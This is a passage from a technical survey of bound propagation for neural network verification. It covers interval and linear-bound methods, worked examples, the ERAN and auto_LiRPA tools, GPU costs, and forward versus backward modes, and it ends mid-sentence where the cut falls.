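# Software frameworks and GPU acceleration for neural network bound propagation

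## What bound propagation computes and why it is expensive

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network gives an acceptable output for every input in some region, whereas testing can only check inputs one at a time. Bound propagation, the core technique in most verification software, takes lower and upper limits on the input, passes them through the network's operations in sequence, and produces limits that the output cannot cross. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) lists nine current verifiers that rely on some form of bound propagation.

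The usual reason to compute bounds is to check robustness. An image classifier can change its answer when an adversary alters each pixel by an amount too small to notice, and there are too many possible altered images to test them all. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) points out that a 784-pixel image with only two permitted values per pixel already has 2^784 versions.

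### Networks, regions and properties

In the simplest case, a network is a chain of two kinds of layer. An affine layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) layer replaces every negative entry with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each entry of these vectors is called a neuron. Convolutions, the standard operation in image networks, are also affine layers, with weight matrices that are mostly zeros.

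The input region is typically a box around one image, in which each pixel may change by at most ε. The property to prove is a linear condition on the outputs. For a classifier, the correct class must score higher than a rival class, so a network with ten classes needs nine such conditions. Verifiers write these conditions as the rows of a matrix C and append C to the network as one more affine layer, so that each score difference becomes an output.

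Bounding the difference between two outputs directly can prove a property that bounding each output separately cannot. In a worked example by Singh and colleagues, one output lies between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. Subtracting those bounds puts the difference between −1 and 5.5, which doesn't prove that the first output is always larger. Bounding the difference directly gives 1 to 4, which does.

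A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Bound propagation on its own is sound but incomplete, because its bounds may fail to prove a property that is true. A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time, usually by branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into smaller ones and bounds each. Deciding robustness exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could take several hours on a network of 300 neurons. Complete verifiers that use branch and bound compute bounds repeatedly, so their running time also depends on how long each round of bounds takes.

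### Intervals

The cheapest form is interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps one lower and one upper number for each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write the interval as a centre μ and a radius r. An affine layer then turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with all its minus signs removed. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, use an equivalent form that shows the reasoning better:

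l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. An output's lower limit is computed from the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights, and the reverse holds for its upper limit. For a ReLU layer, applying the ReLU to both input limits gives the output limits.

Interval propagation takes about as much compute as running the network twice, but its bounds are loose. An interval contains no information about how two neurons vary together, so each affine layer has to allow for all of its inputs taking their worst values at once, even when no single input to the network could cause that.

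### Linear bounds and backward substitution

Linear bounds keep some of that information. Two groups developed nearly the same method for computing them within a few months of each other, Zhang and colleagues with CROWN and Singh and colleagues with DeepPoly. The wider family of methods is also called LiRPA, for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis.

Affine layers need no approximation, so the only difficulty is the ReLU. Suppose that its input y lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU changes nothing, and if u ≤ 0 its output is always zero. Both cases are exact. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, and the method encloses its bent graph between two straight lines:

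αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, so its slope is u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. CROWN and DeepPoly both set α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. Later tools tune α by gradient steps.

Singh and colleagues keep only one of the two lower lines, 0 and y, for each unstable neuron, because keeping both would split an expression with p unstable neurons whose coefficients require a lower line into 2^p expressions.

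Using these lines, the method works backwards from the quantity it has to bound. It writes that quantity as a linear expression in the neurons of the last layer, then replaces those neurons with expressions in the layer before, repeating this until only the network's inputs remain. At each ReLU, the sign of the neuron's coefficient determines which line to use. For an upper bound, the method uses the upper line if the coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative. For a lower bound, it does the reverse.

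In matrix form, a backward bound pass carries a coefficient matrix A and a vector of constants d. A has a row for each quantity being bounded and a column for each neuron in the current layer. Going back through an affine layer replaces A with AW and adds Ab to d. Going back through a ReLU layer multiplies each entry of A by the slope of the selected line and adds the intercepts to d. At the input, the largest value over the box for each row is the value at the centre of the box plus ε times the sum of the row's absolute coefficients.

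### A worked example

Take two inputs x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and let

y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = x1 − x2, z = ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2).

This is the first part of the network that Singh and colleagues use to introduce DeepPoly. How large can z get?

With IBP, y1 and y2 both lie between −2 and 2, each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, so z is at most 4. But y1 reaches 2 only at x1 = x2 = 1, where y2 is 0, so the two neurons cannot both reach their maximum at the same input. IBP does not account for this because it bounds each neuron separately.

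For the linear bounds, l = −2 and u = 2 give an upper line of ½y + 1 for both neurons. Both coefficients in z are positive, so both neurons take that line:

z ≤ ½y1 + ½y2 + 2 = ½(x1 + x2) + ½(x1 − x2) + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound improves from 4 to 3 entirely because the x2 terms cancel. The true maximum is 2, and the remaining gap comes from the two straight lines, which lie above the ReLU everywhere except at the ends of the interval.

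The lower bound on z depends on α. With α = 0 for both neurons, the bound is 0, which is exact. With α = 1 for both, the bound is y1 + y2 = 2x1, which can fall to −2. The two areas are equal in this case, and for such ties the published DeepPoly rule uses slope 0, while the CROWN rule uses slope 1.

The slope can also affect upper bounds. In ReLU(y1) − ReLU(y2), the second coefficient is negative, so the upper bound uses the second neuron's lower line. The upper bound is 2 with α = 0, which is again exact, and 3 with α = 1.

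### Intermediate bounds and the cost

The lines for an unstable neuron depend on l and u, so the method needs numerical bounds on the input of every ReLU, called intermediate bounds, before it can substitute through that ReLU. In the example, interval arithmetic was enough to compute them because it is exact for the first affine layer, but it is not exact deeper in the network.

Suppose that the next neuron computes ReLU(z − 3.5). If IBP gives the bound z ≤ 4, the input of this ReLU can reach 0.5, so the neuron counts as unstable. With the tighter bound z ≤ 3, the input never exceeds −0.5, so the output is always zero and needs no approximation. Loose intermediate bounds therefore make more neurons count as unstable, and they also worsen the lines used to approximate neurons that really are unstable.

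To get tight bounds, the method treats each hidden layer as if it were the output and runs a separate backward pass from it. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes the recursion, in which the bounds for layer k require the finished bounds of layers 1 to k − 1. A single pass cannot cover all layers because the pass for a later layer needs lines that depend on the earlier layers' bounds.

The cost follows from counting matrix products. Take n affine layers with N neurons each.

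- The pass for layer k begins with the N rows of that layer's weight matrix and goes back through k − 1 earlier affine layers.
- Each of these steps multiplies two N-by-N matrices. The result has N² entries, and each entry is a sum of N products, which makes N³ multiplications.
- A ReLU step only rescales the entries of A, at a cost of order N², which is small by comparison.

The pass for layer k thus takes about (k − 1)·N³ multiplications. Adding up the passes for all layers gives n(n − 1)/2 · N³, which is of order n²·N³. Zhang and colleagues derive the same order, as do Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*.

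For a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, computing the upper bounds takes 45 billion multiplications, and the lower bounds take as many again. Running the same network on a single input takes 10 million. Doubling the network's width increases the number of multiplications needed for the bounds about eightfold, and doubling its depth increases it about fourfold.

The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) says that backward bound propagation takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation. This is right for a final pass, where A has one or a few rows. When a pass starts from a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, A has 1,000 rows, and the pass does about 1,000 times the arithmetic of a one-row pass.

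Zhang and colleagues measured their method on one core of a 2.0 GHz server processor. For a box-shaped region, it took an average of 49 seconds per image on a network with six layers of 2,048 neurons, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. That time includes several rounds of computing bounds, because it covers a search for the largest ε the method could certify. This was fast for 2018 but still slow for a network far smaller than those in practical use.

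*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a hybrid that needs less computation. It takes all intermediate bounds from IBP and runs a single backward pass at the end. This removes the factor that the hidden layers add to the computation, but the lines bounding each activation are then based on IBP's looser intervals.

### Why the work suits a GPU

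A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor for doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Its arithmetic units sit in groups, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, and a program on it runs as a large number of threads, each with its own small share of the data. NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide* compares a server that has two 32-core CPUs, and so runs 64 threads or a small multiple of that, with a GPU that has 80 multiprocessors and keeps more than 160,000 threads active. (CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs.)

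Backward substitution suits a GPU well. Each row of A belongs to a different neuron, and computing it only requires reading data from earlier layers, so the GPU can process all the rows of a layer in parallel. The layers still have to be processed one after another.

A second advantage of matrix products is that the GPU uses each number it fetches from memory in many operations, since multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes N³ multiplications on only about N² numbers. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* reports that an affine layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs performs 315 operations per byte of memory traffic when it processes 512 input vectors at once, so arithmetic limits the layer's speed. With one vector, it performs one operation per byte, and the arithmetic units mostly wait for data. A backward pass from a wide hidden layer resembles the 512-vector case, while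 IBP on a single region resembles the one-vector case, so a GPU helps IBP much less unless the software handles many regions together.

Memory is the main obstacle. A full coefficient matrix between two layers of 100,000 neurons each has ten billion entries, which take up 40 GB at four bytes per entry. Separate matrices for the lower and upper bounds would need 80 GB, the most memory available on an NVIDIA A100 data-centre GPU, leaving no room for the network's weights.

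Moving the overflow to the CPU's memory is possible but slow. According to Elafrou and Thomas Collignon (2024), in *Introduction to CUDA Performance Optimization*, the newer H200 has 141 GB of memory, which it reads at 4.8 terabytes per second, while its link to the CPU carries 128 GB per second in both directions combined. At those rates, the GPU could read a 40 GB matrix from its own memory in under a hundredth of a second, but fetching it from the CPU would take more than half a second at every layer of every pass.

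## ERAN and the hand-written analysers

Before general libraries for bound propagation existed, researchers derived and coded every bounding rule by hand. Much of this work came from one group at ETH Zurich, which built the analysers AI2, DeepZ and DeepPoly and then gathered their methods into one tool, ERAN (ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks).

### From AI2 to DeepPoly

Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) based *AI2* on abstract interpretation, a method for analysing ordinary computer programs that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. Abstract interpretation runs a program on a shape that contains all the possible values instead of on one value at a time. An abstract domain is the family of permitted shapes, and an abstract transformer is the rule that computes the shape after an operation from the shape before it. IBP is the special case in which every shape is a box.

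AI2 got its best results from zonotopes. A zonotope describes each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, which are unknowns between −1 and 1 that several neurons can share. In the earlier network, z = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so they can be written as the noise symbols e1 and e2. The inputs to the two ReLUs are then y1 = e1 + e2 and y2 = e1 − e2, and the shared symbols preserve the relation between them, which intervals lose. Zonotopes handle affine layers exactly.

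The ReLU was harder to implement because Gehr and colleagues wrote AI2 in the D programming language on top of Apron, an existing library of domains for program analysis, and had to build the ReLU from general-purpose operations. AI2 processed each layer one neuron at a time. It split the shape into the part where the neuron's input was negative and the part where it was not, set the neuron's value to zero in the first part and left the second unchanged, then enclosed both results in a new shape.

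On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, intervals proved 11 of 60 robustness properties and zonotopes proved 43. Reluplex proved none within an hour per property. Gehr and colleagues also analysed a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and runs finished within an hour on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and 512 GB of memory. They report that their convolutional networks had up to 53,000 neurons.

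Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, kept the zonotopes and replaced the cutting and joining with a formula. Their analyser, DeepZ, encloses the output of an unstable neuron with input y in

λy + μ + μe, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Here e is a new noise symbol. The formula describes a band between two parallel lines of slope λ, and it changes only one neuron, so a program can process all the neurons of a layer in parallel. In the example, λ and μ are both ½, and adding the two neurons gives

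z = e1 + 1 + ½e3 + ½e4,

which lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound of 3 matches the one from linear bounds, but the lower bound is worse even than the 0 that IBP finds. A zonotope needs the same slope above and below, so DeepZ can't use the flat lower line that makes the bound exact.

DeepPoly dropped that restriction but needs backward passes, whereas DeepZ only propagates forwards. DeepZ's computation still grows with the number of unstable neurons, since each one adds a noise symbol that all later layers must include. A larger ε therefore slows DeepZ by making more neurons unstable.

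### What the original experiments measured

The DeepPoly paper compares both analysers on large convolutional networks, using the first 100 test images of each dataset and skipping any that the network misclassified. The times are averages per image on a 14-core, 2.6 GHz Intel Xeon with 512 GB of memory. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
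|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

These networks were large for the time, but the group had trained all of them with DiffAI, a certified training method that makes networks easier to verify. Without such training, many proofs failed even on much smaller networks. On a fully connected MNIST network with 1,810 hidden neurons and ε = 0.01, DeepPoly proved 69% of the properties and DeepZ 46%. The number of neurons is therefore a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify.

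DeepPoly was up to four times faster than DeepZ on that fully connected network but several times slower on the convolutional ones. Singh and colleagues traced the difference to sparsity. Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on a small patch of the previous layer, and DeepZ's code took better advantage of the resulting zeros. The group later addressed this weakness in GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly.

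Another experiment in the DeepPoly paper shows how quickly the time for repeated runs adds up. The aim was to prove that a network still recognised one image of the digit 3 after a small change to every pixel and any rotation between −45 and 65 degrees. A single box around all the rotated images was far too loose, so Singh and colleagues covered the range with 220 smaller boxes and ran DeepPoly on each. The runs took five and a half minutes, about 1.5 seconds per box, and computing the boxes took another two and a half minutes.

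### How ERAN is built

ERAN has a front end in Python, a numerical library underneath it, and an optional connection to a solver. The user supplies a trained network, a value of ε and the name of a domain. The front end reads the network from a TensorFlow file or from ONNX, an exchange format for trained networks, and translates it into a sequence of simple steps. The DeepPoly paper needs only four kinds of step:

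- affine steps
- ReLU
- sigmoid and tanh, two smooth S-shaped activation functions
- max pooling, which takes the largest value in a group of neurons

The DeepZ and DeepPoly transformers for these steps are in ELINA, the ETH Library for Numerical Analysis, which also contains older domains for analysing ordinary programs. ETH Zurich speeds up all of those older domains with standard techniques from linear algebra, such as vector instructions and careful memory access. The ETH group wrote the DeepZ transformers in C for speed, in both sequential and parallel versions.

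The solver is Gurobi, commercial software for linear and mixed-integer linear programs. A linear program maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. A mixed-integer program can also require some variables to be whole numbers, so a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can record which side of zero a ReLU's input falls on. This encodes the ReLU exactly, but in the worst case the solver has to explore both sides of every unstable neuron.

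Two of ERAN's analyses, RefineZono and RefinePoly, start with DeepZ or DeepPoly bounds and use Gurobi to tighten l and u for chosen neurons before computing the lines for those neurons. RefinePoly also bounds small groups of ReLU neurons jointly.

The extra precision takes much more computing time. In slides titled *Safe and Robust Deep Learning*, Singh compares DeepPoly with kPoly, which combines DeepPoly with a mixed-integer solver. On an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons, the share of cases proved rose from 21% to 44%, while the average time rose from 0.3 to 151 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 neurons, the share rose only from 39% to 40%, while the time rose from 49 to 2,882 seconds.

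ERAN's default time limit for these solver problems is one second, and ETH Zurich warns in the documentation that results vary with processor speed. The same analysis of the same network can therefore prove different numbers of properties on different computers.

ERAN can also work as a complete verifier by passing the whole problem to the solver together with the bounds it has computed. Singh reports that ERAN took 227 seconds on a benchmark from ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, while Reluplex took more than 32 hours. Good bounds help because they determine whether many neurons are active or inactive before the solver starts.

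### What ERAN did well

ERAN put several domains behind one front end, which made them easier to compare. A user could switch from DeepZ to DeepPoly with one command-line option and keep the network, images and property the same. When a proof failed, ERAN searched for an adversarial image, so a user could sometimes learn that the property was false and not just unproved.

The ETH Zurich group also published its test networks, so other researchers could measure their tools on the same ones. It offers more than 60 trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for download, ranging from 110 to about 967,000 neurons. Many come in versions with and without defensive training.

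ERAN guarded against rounding errors, which was unusual for its time. Computers store numbers to limited precision, and a rounding error can push a computed upper bound slightly below the true maximum. DeepZ and DeepPoly replace each coefficient with a tiny interval, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up, so that the interval always contains the exact value. Singh and colleagues point out that Reluplex and Fast-Lin, a forerunner of CROWN, had no such protection. ERAN's guarantee does not cover results from its solver, Gurobi, which does not round this way.

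### What a new layer type required

The sigmoid function is an example of how much work one operation took. For an input between l and u, DeepPoly needs one line below the curve and one above it. Each line can have one of two slopes, either that of the straight line joining the curve's points at l and u, or the smaller of the curve's own slopes at those points.

If the whole interval is positive, the curve bends downwards, so the line joining its ends lies below it and serves as the lower bound. Otherwise, the lower line starts at the curve's left end and takes the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends. This is safe because an S-shaped curve is at least that steep throughout the interval. The upper line follows the mirror-image rule. For inputs between −2 and 2, both lines have a slope of about 0.105 and are about 0.34 apart.

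These rules were proved correct, but rounding can still make code that implements them wrong. Over a short interval, it can tilt the line joining the curve's endpoints enough to cross the curve. Singh and colleagues found that this happened frequently for small perturbations. Their code detects the problem and uses a box instead.

DeepZ needed a separate derivation for the same function because its two bounding lines must be parallel. It always uses the smaller slope, even where DeepPoly could use a tighter line, and adds a noise symbol to cover the gap between them. In the DeepZ paper, Singh and colleagues call the design of sound, fast and precise transformers the hardest part of this kind of analysis. Each domain can also need its own rule for each operation, so ten operations in three domains can require thirty rules, each with its own proof, rounding analysis and code.

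Support could therefore differ between domains in the same tool. In ERAN's published results, DeepZ proves 95% of the properties on Skip, a network of 71,650 neurons with two parallel branches, while the entry for DeepPoly is "N/A". ETH Zurich gives no reason, but the lack of a rule or code for joining the branches would explain it.

A verifier could fail to load a network even when bounds were known for all of its operations, leaving the user to rewrite the network. *DNNV* (2021), which describes a tool for running different verifiers on the same problem, found little overlap between the formats that verifiers accepted. Those that read ONNX still supported different sets of operations.

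### The same labour in the CROWN line

Researchers working on CROWN and related methods went through the same process for each new architecture. Xu and colleagues list four examples. Wong and colleagues handled residual networks, in which skip connections add a layer's input to a later layer's output, and Zügner and Günnemann handled graph convolutional networks, which combine the features of neighbouring nodes. Ko and colleagues extended CROWN to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and Shi and colleagues extended it to transformers, the architecture behind modern language models.

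Some of these extensions needed new mathematics. Recurrent networks with gates and transformers both multiply two quantities that depend on the input, and a ReLU rule is no help with a product. Suppose that x is at least lx and y is at least ly. Then (x − lx)(y − ly) cannot be negative, and expanding it gives a linear lower bound on the product:

xy ≥ ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly.

An upper bound follows in the same way from (x − lx)(uy − y) ≥ 0, where uy is the upper limit of y.

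A skip connection needs no new bound because it only adds two vectors, which is an affine operation. The backward pass reaches the same earlier layer by two routes, so the program has to add the coefficient matrices from both. This addition is simple, but a program written for a plain chain of layers has no code for it.

Xu and colleagues compare this period to the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers wrote the gradient code for each network by hand. Automatic differentiation made this unnecessary by storing a derivative rule for each basic operation and combining the rules with the chain rule, for any architecture. The comparison supports the case for the library they were introducing, and they apply it to implementations that each served a single architecture. It fits ERAN less well, because ERAN already built its analyses from reusable rules for each operation.

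These tools were sometimes limited by software rather than theory. Singh and colleagues describe DeepPoly for layered networks but note that the method works unchanged on more general network shapes. By early 2019, the mathematics was already available for networks built only from affine layers, ReLUs and skip connections, but someone still had to write software that could follow any graph. The analogy with differentiation is also imperfect because a derivative has one correct value, whereas an unstable ReLU has many valid linear lower bounds, and choosing among them requires intermediate bounds.

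### Maintenance and present use

ERAN's installation instructions are dated. ETH Zurich specifies Python 3.6 or later, TensorFlow 1.11 or later and Gurobi 9.1.2, and the newest paper in its list of publications is from 2022. ELINA 1.3.2 dates from September 2021, according to OCaml's *package elina* (2021), and OCaml still listed that version in May 2026.

People can still run ERAN through other tools such as DNNV, whose documentation on Ecosyste.ms includes an option that selects ERAN as the verifier. Researchers also still compare new systems with it. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) used ERAN as a CPU baseline in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*. Their system, Scepter, ran DeepPoly 87 times faster than ERAN and DeepZ 522 times faster.

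## Deriving bounds automatically on any computational graph

auto_LiRPA is a library that computes bounds for a network written in PyTorch, a widely used deep learning framework, without any code specific to the network's architecture. Xu and colleagues wrote it, and the release history in Ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA* begins in February 2020. Someone still has to derive a bounding rule for each type of operation. The library takes over the next step, which is to combine those rules for whatever arrangement of operations the network contains.

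### From a PyTorch model to a graph

The library represents a network as a computational graph. Each node holds a vector of numbers, and an arrow runs from each node to every node that uses its value. The arrows must not form a loop. Nodes without incoming arrows, such as the input image or a weight matrix, are called independent. Every other node is dependent and applies one operation, such as a matrix product or a ReLU, to the values of the nodes that feed it.

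To build the graph, the user passes the model and an example input to a class called BoundedModule. The library traces the model, which means that it records the operations the model performs on the example, and translates them into ONNX operations. It then creates an object for each one. According to auto_LiRPA's *API Usage*, such an object can have four functions:

- the ordinary computation
- a rule for intervals
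- a rule for linear bounds in forward mode
- a rule for linear bounds in backward mode

The example in auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start* adds four calls to ordinary PyTorch code. They wrap the model, define a perturbation (a change of at most 0.1 to each input value), attach it to the input and compute the bounds. Changing one argument of the last call switches the method from IBP to CROWN or α-CROWN.

Xu and colleagues compared their library with seven earlier implementations, including ERAN and the original CROWN code. Theirs was the only one that worked on a user's existing model code without manual conversion. ERAN also handled general architectures, but it did not support certified training, which requires differentiable bounds.

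### Forward mode

In forward mode, every node i carries two linear functions of X, the perturbed inputs of the graph:

LᵢX + bᵢ ≤ hᵢ ≤ UᵢX + cᵢ.

Here hᵢ is the node's value. At a perturbed input, both functions are simply the input itself. At a dependent node, a rule Gᵢ takes the functions of the nodes that feed it and returns a new pair. For an affine operation with weight matrix W and one incoming node j, the coefficients are

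Lᵢ = W⁺Lⱼ + W⁻Uⱼ and Uᵢ = W⁺Uⱼ + W⁻Lⱼ.

This is the IBP formula with coefficient matrices in place of numerical bounds. For a ReLU, Gᵢ substitutes the two functions into the lines that bound the ReLU from above and below.

This extends easily to any graph. To bound a node, the library first bounds the nodes that feed it and stores the resulting functions. Skip connections work because two later nodes can use the same stored functions.

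### Backward mode

Backward mode starts at the output node o. The library keeps a coefficient matrix Aᵢ for each node i and a single vector d for the whole graph. For an upper bound, the following inequality holds at every step and for every permitted input:

hₒ ≤ Σ Aᵢhᵢ + d, summed over all nodes i.

At the start, Aₒ is the identity matrix and everything else is zero, so the inequality only states that hₒ ≤ hₒ. The library then removes dependent nodes from the sum one at a time. For node i, a rule Fᵢ takes Aᵢ and returns a matrix Λⱼ for each node j that feeds i, plus a vector Δ, such that

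Aᵢhᵢ ≤ Σ Λⱼhⱼ + Δ.

The library adds each Λⱼ to Aⱼ, adds Δ to d and sets Aᵢ to zero. This cannot decrease the right-hand side of the main inequality, so the inequality still holds. Once every dependent node has a zero matrix, the bound is a linear function of the independent nodes alone. Lower bounds use separate matrices and the reverse inequality.

Three kinds of rule cover most networks. For an affine operation Wx + b, Λ is AW and Δ is Ab, as in a plain chain of layers. For a function of one variable, such as a ReLU or sigmoid, suppose that the lower line has slope s and intercept t, and the upper line has slope s′ and intercept t′. The rule for an upper bound is then

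Λ = A⁺diag(s′) + A⁻diag(s) and Δ = A⁺t′ + A⁻t,

where diag(s) is a matrix with the slopes on its diagonal. Functions of two variables, such as products and quotients, return one matrix for each variable. Multiplying two matrices that both vary needs no further rule, because it consists of products followed by sums.

The order of the steps is where general graphs differ from chains of layers. Before the pass begins, the library gives each node a pending count, the number of nodes that use its value and that the output depends on. It then proceeds as follows:

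1. Put the output node in a queue.
2. Take a node from the queue, apply its rule Fᵢ and add the results to the nodes that feed it.
3. Reduce the pending count of each of those nodes by one.
4. Put a dependent node in the queue when its count reaches zero.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

The count has to leave out nodes that the output doesn't depend on. When a pass starts from a hidden layer, an earlier node may also feed a skip connection that goes past that layer. The pass never visits the far end of the connection, so a count that included it would never reach zero.

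Xu and colleagues prove that the pass visits each dependent node exactly once, after it has visited every relevant node that uses that node's value. The library can compute the intermediate bounds by running the same algorithm from the input of each nonlinear operation, or by using a method that needs less computation.

### A skip connection worked through

Take two inputs x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and let

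h = x1 + x2, r = ReLU(h), o = r − h.

The output o uses h twice, once through the ReLU, whose output is r, and once directly, as in a residual network. Because o equals ReLU(−h), its true range is 0 to 2. IBP bounds r between 0 and 2 and h between −2 and 2, but it treats r and h as unrelated, so it returns a range of −2 to 4 for o.

For the backward upper bound, the pass begins by giving r the coefficient 1 and h the coefficient −1. Two nodes use h, and the pass has only processed one of them, so h has to wait. At the ReLU, the upper line is ½h + 1, which adds ½ to the coefficient of h and 1 to d. Only now does h enter the queue, with the coefficient −½:

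o ≤ −½h + 1 = −½x1 − ½x2 + 1 ≤ 2.

For the lower bound, the line r ≥ h (slope 1) adds 1 to the coefficient of −1, so the terms cancel and the bound is 0. Both bounds are exact. With slope 0, nothing cancels and the lower bound is −2, no better than IBP. On the interval from −2 to 2, u equals |l|. The version of the slope rule in the auto_LiRPA paper selects slope 1 only when u is strictly greater than |l|, so it would choose slope 0, the worse option here. Tuning the slope by gradient steps would correct this.

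Suppose a program processed h as soon as the first coefficient arrived. It would pass −1 on to x1 and x2 before the ½ from the ReLU reached h. Dropping the ½ would give the bound o ≤ 1 − x1 − x2, which is false at x1 = x2 = 1, where the output is 0 and the right-hand side is −1.

Processing h a second time would correct the result in this example, but with k skip connections in a row, a program that follows each route separately can visit the earliest node 2^k times. If the shared node were an unstable ReLU, separate visits would also loosen the bound. The program would apply the upper line to the coefficient ½ and the lower line to −1, whereas adding the coefficients first gives −½, which uses only the lower line.

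LeCates and Wu use the same pending counts in Luna, a bound propagator written in C++. A fixed reverse topological order would be enough, contrary to what they argue, because it places each node after all the nodes that use it. The soundness proof for auto_LiRPA numbers the nodes this way.

A program must also avoid counting constants twice. If the output were o = r − h + 1, its range would be 1 to 3. A program that sent the constant along both routes with the coefficients would count the 1 twice when the routes met at h, giving a lower bound of 2. That bound is false because o equals 1 whenever h is positive. auto_LiRPA prevents this by adding every constant once to the shared vector d, while Luna sends each constant along only one of the routes.

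### What each mode costs

Backward mode propagates one row of coefficients for each quantity it bounds, and forward mode propagates one coefficient per neuron for each perturbed input. Xu and colleagues derive the running times below, where T is the time for one ordinary run of the network. The last column evaluates them for the CIFAR-10 ConvBig network from the ERAN experiments, which has 3,072 inputs, 62,464 hidden neurons and 10 outputs.

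| Mode | Time grows with | Approximate cost for ConvBig |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | T | 2 T |
| IBP for hidden layers, then one backward pass | T × outputs | 10 T |
| Forward | T × perturbed inputs | 3,000 T |
| Forward for hidden layers, then one backward pass | T × (perturbed inputs + outputs) | 3,000 T |
| Backward from every layer | T × (hidden neurons + outputs) | 62,000 T |

These figures are rough and ignore most constant factors. The last one is too high because a pass from an early layer covers only part of the network. Still, they show why the mode that uses IBP for hidden layers became the usual choice for training, where the program has to compute bounds at every step. Loss fusion also removes the factor for the number of outputs.

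Forward mode suits networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have five, so forward mode takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary run. Xu and colleagues also suggest it for generative models, whose outputs can far outnumber their inputs.

However, forward bounds are often looser. Xu and colleagues show this on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output, with 0 as the lower linear bound for every unstable ReLU.

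| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −56 | 32 |
| Forward | −56 | 24.3 |
| Backward | −42 | 24.3 |
| True range | −33 | 18.9 |

The lower bounds differ because of a single neuron. The output is −2p + q, where p = ReLU(4a − 2b), q = ReLU(2a + b), and a and b are the first-layer neurons. Backward mode replaces p with its upper line, which leaves the terms −3.5a from p and 2a from q. It adds these to get −1.5a before choosing a line for a.

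Forward mode has to bound q before accounting for how the output depends on it. The lower bound for q replaces 2a with 0, so nothing offsets the −3.5a term. Since a can be as large as 7 and the constant is −31.5, forward mode gets −31.5 − 24.5 = −56, while backward mode gets −31.5 − 10.5 = −42. Backward mode gets the tighter bound because it adds up the contributions from all routes to a neuron before approximating it, as it did with the skip connection.

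### Comparison with automatic differentiation

Like backward bound propagation, PyTorch's gradient computation starts at the output and adds up the contributions at a node whose output feeds several others. If no neuron is unstable over the input region, a ReLU network is affine there, and the coefficient matrix that reaches the input equals the network's gradient.

The chain rule is exact, but when a network has unstable neurons, bound propagation approximates some operations, and each approximation can widen the bounds. A program can therefore process a graph correctly and still return bounds too wide to prove anything.

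Rewriting a network's formula in an equivalent form leaves its gradient unchanged, but can also change its computed bounds a great deal. For x between −1 and 1, the true range of x·x is 0 to 1. A general product rule that treats the two factors as unrelated gives the lower bound −2x − 1, which can fall to −3. A rule written for squares can use the constant lower bound 0, which is the true minimum.

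auto_LiRPA also makes use of automatic differentiation directly. It computes its bounds with PyTorch operations, so PyTorch can differentiate the bounds with respect to the network's weights or the relaxation slopes. Certified training and α-CROWN both depend on this.

### Perturbed weights

A weight matrix is an independent node, like an image, so the same algorithm can bound the effect of changing the weights. When the image is fixed, the first layer is an affine function of its weights. Deeper layers multiply perturbed weights by activations that also vary, so they need the product rule.

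Xu and colleagues used this to examine a hypothesis about why networks perform well on new data. Some researchers think it helps if the loss, the error measure that training minimises, stays nearly flat around the trained weights. The library can find a number C such that

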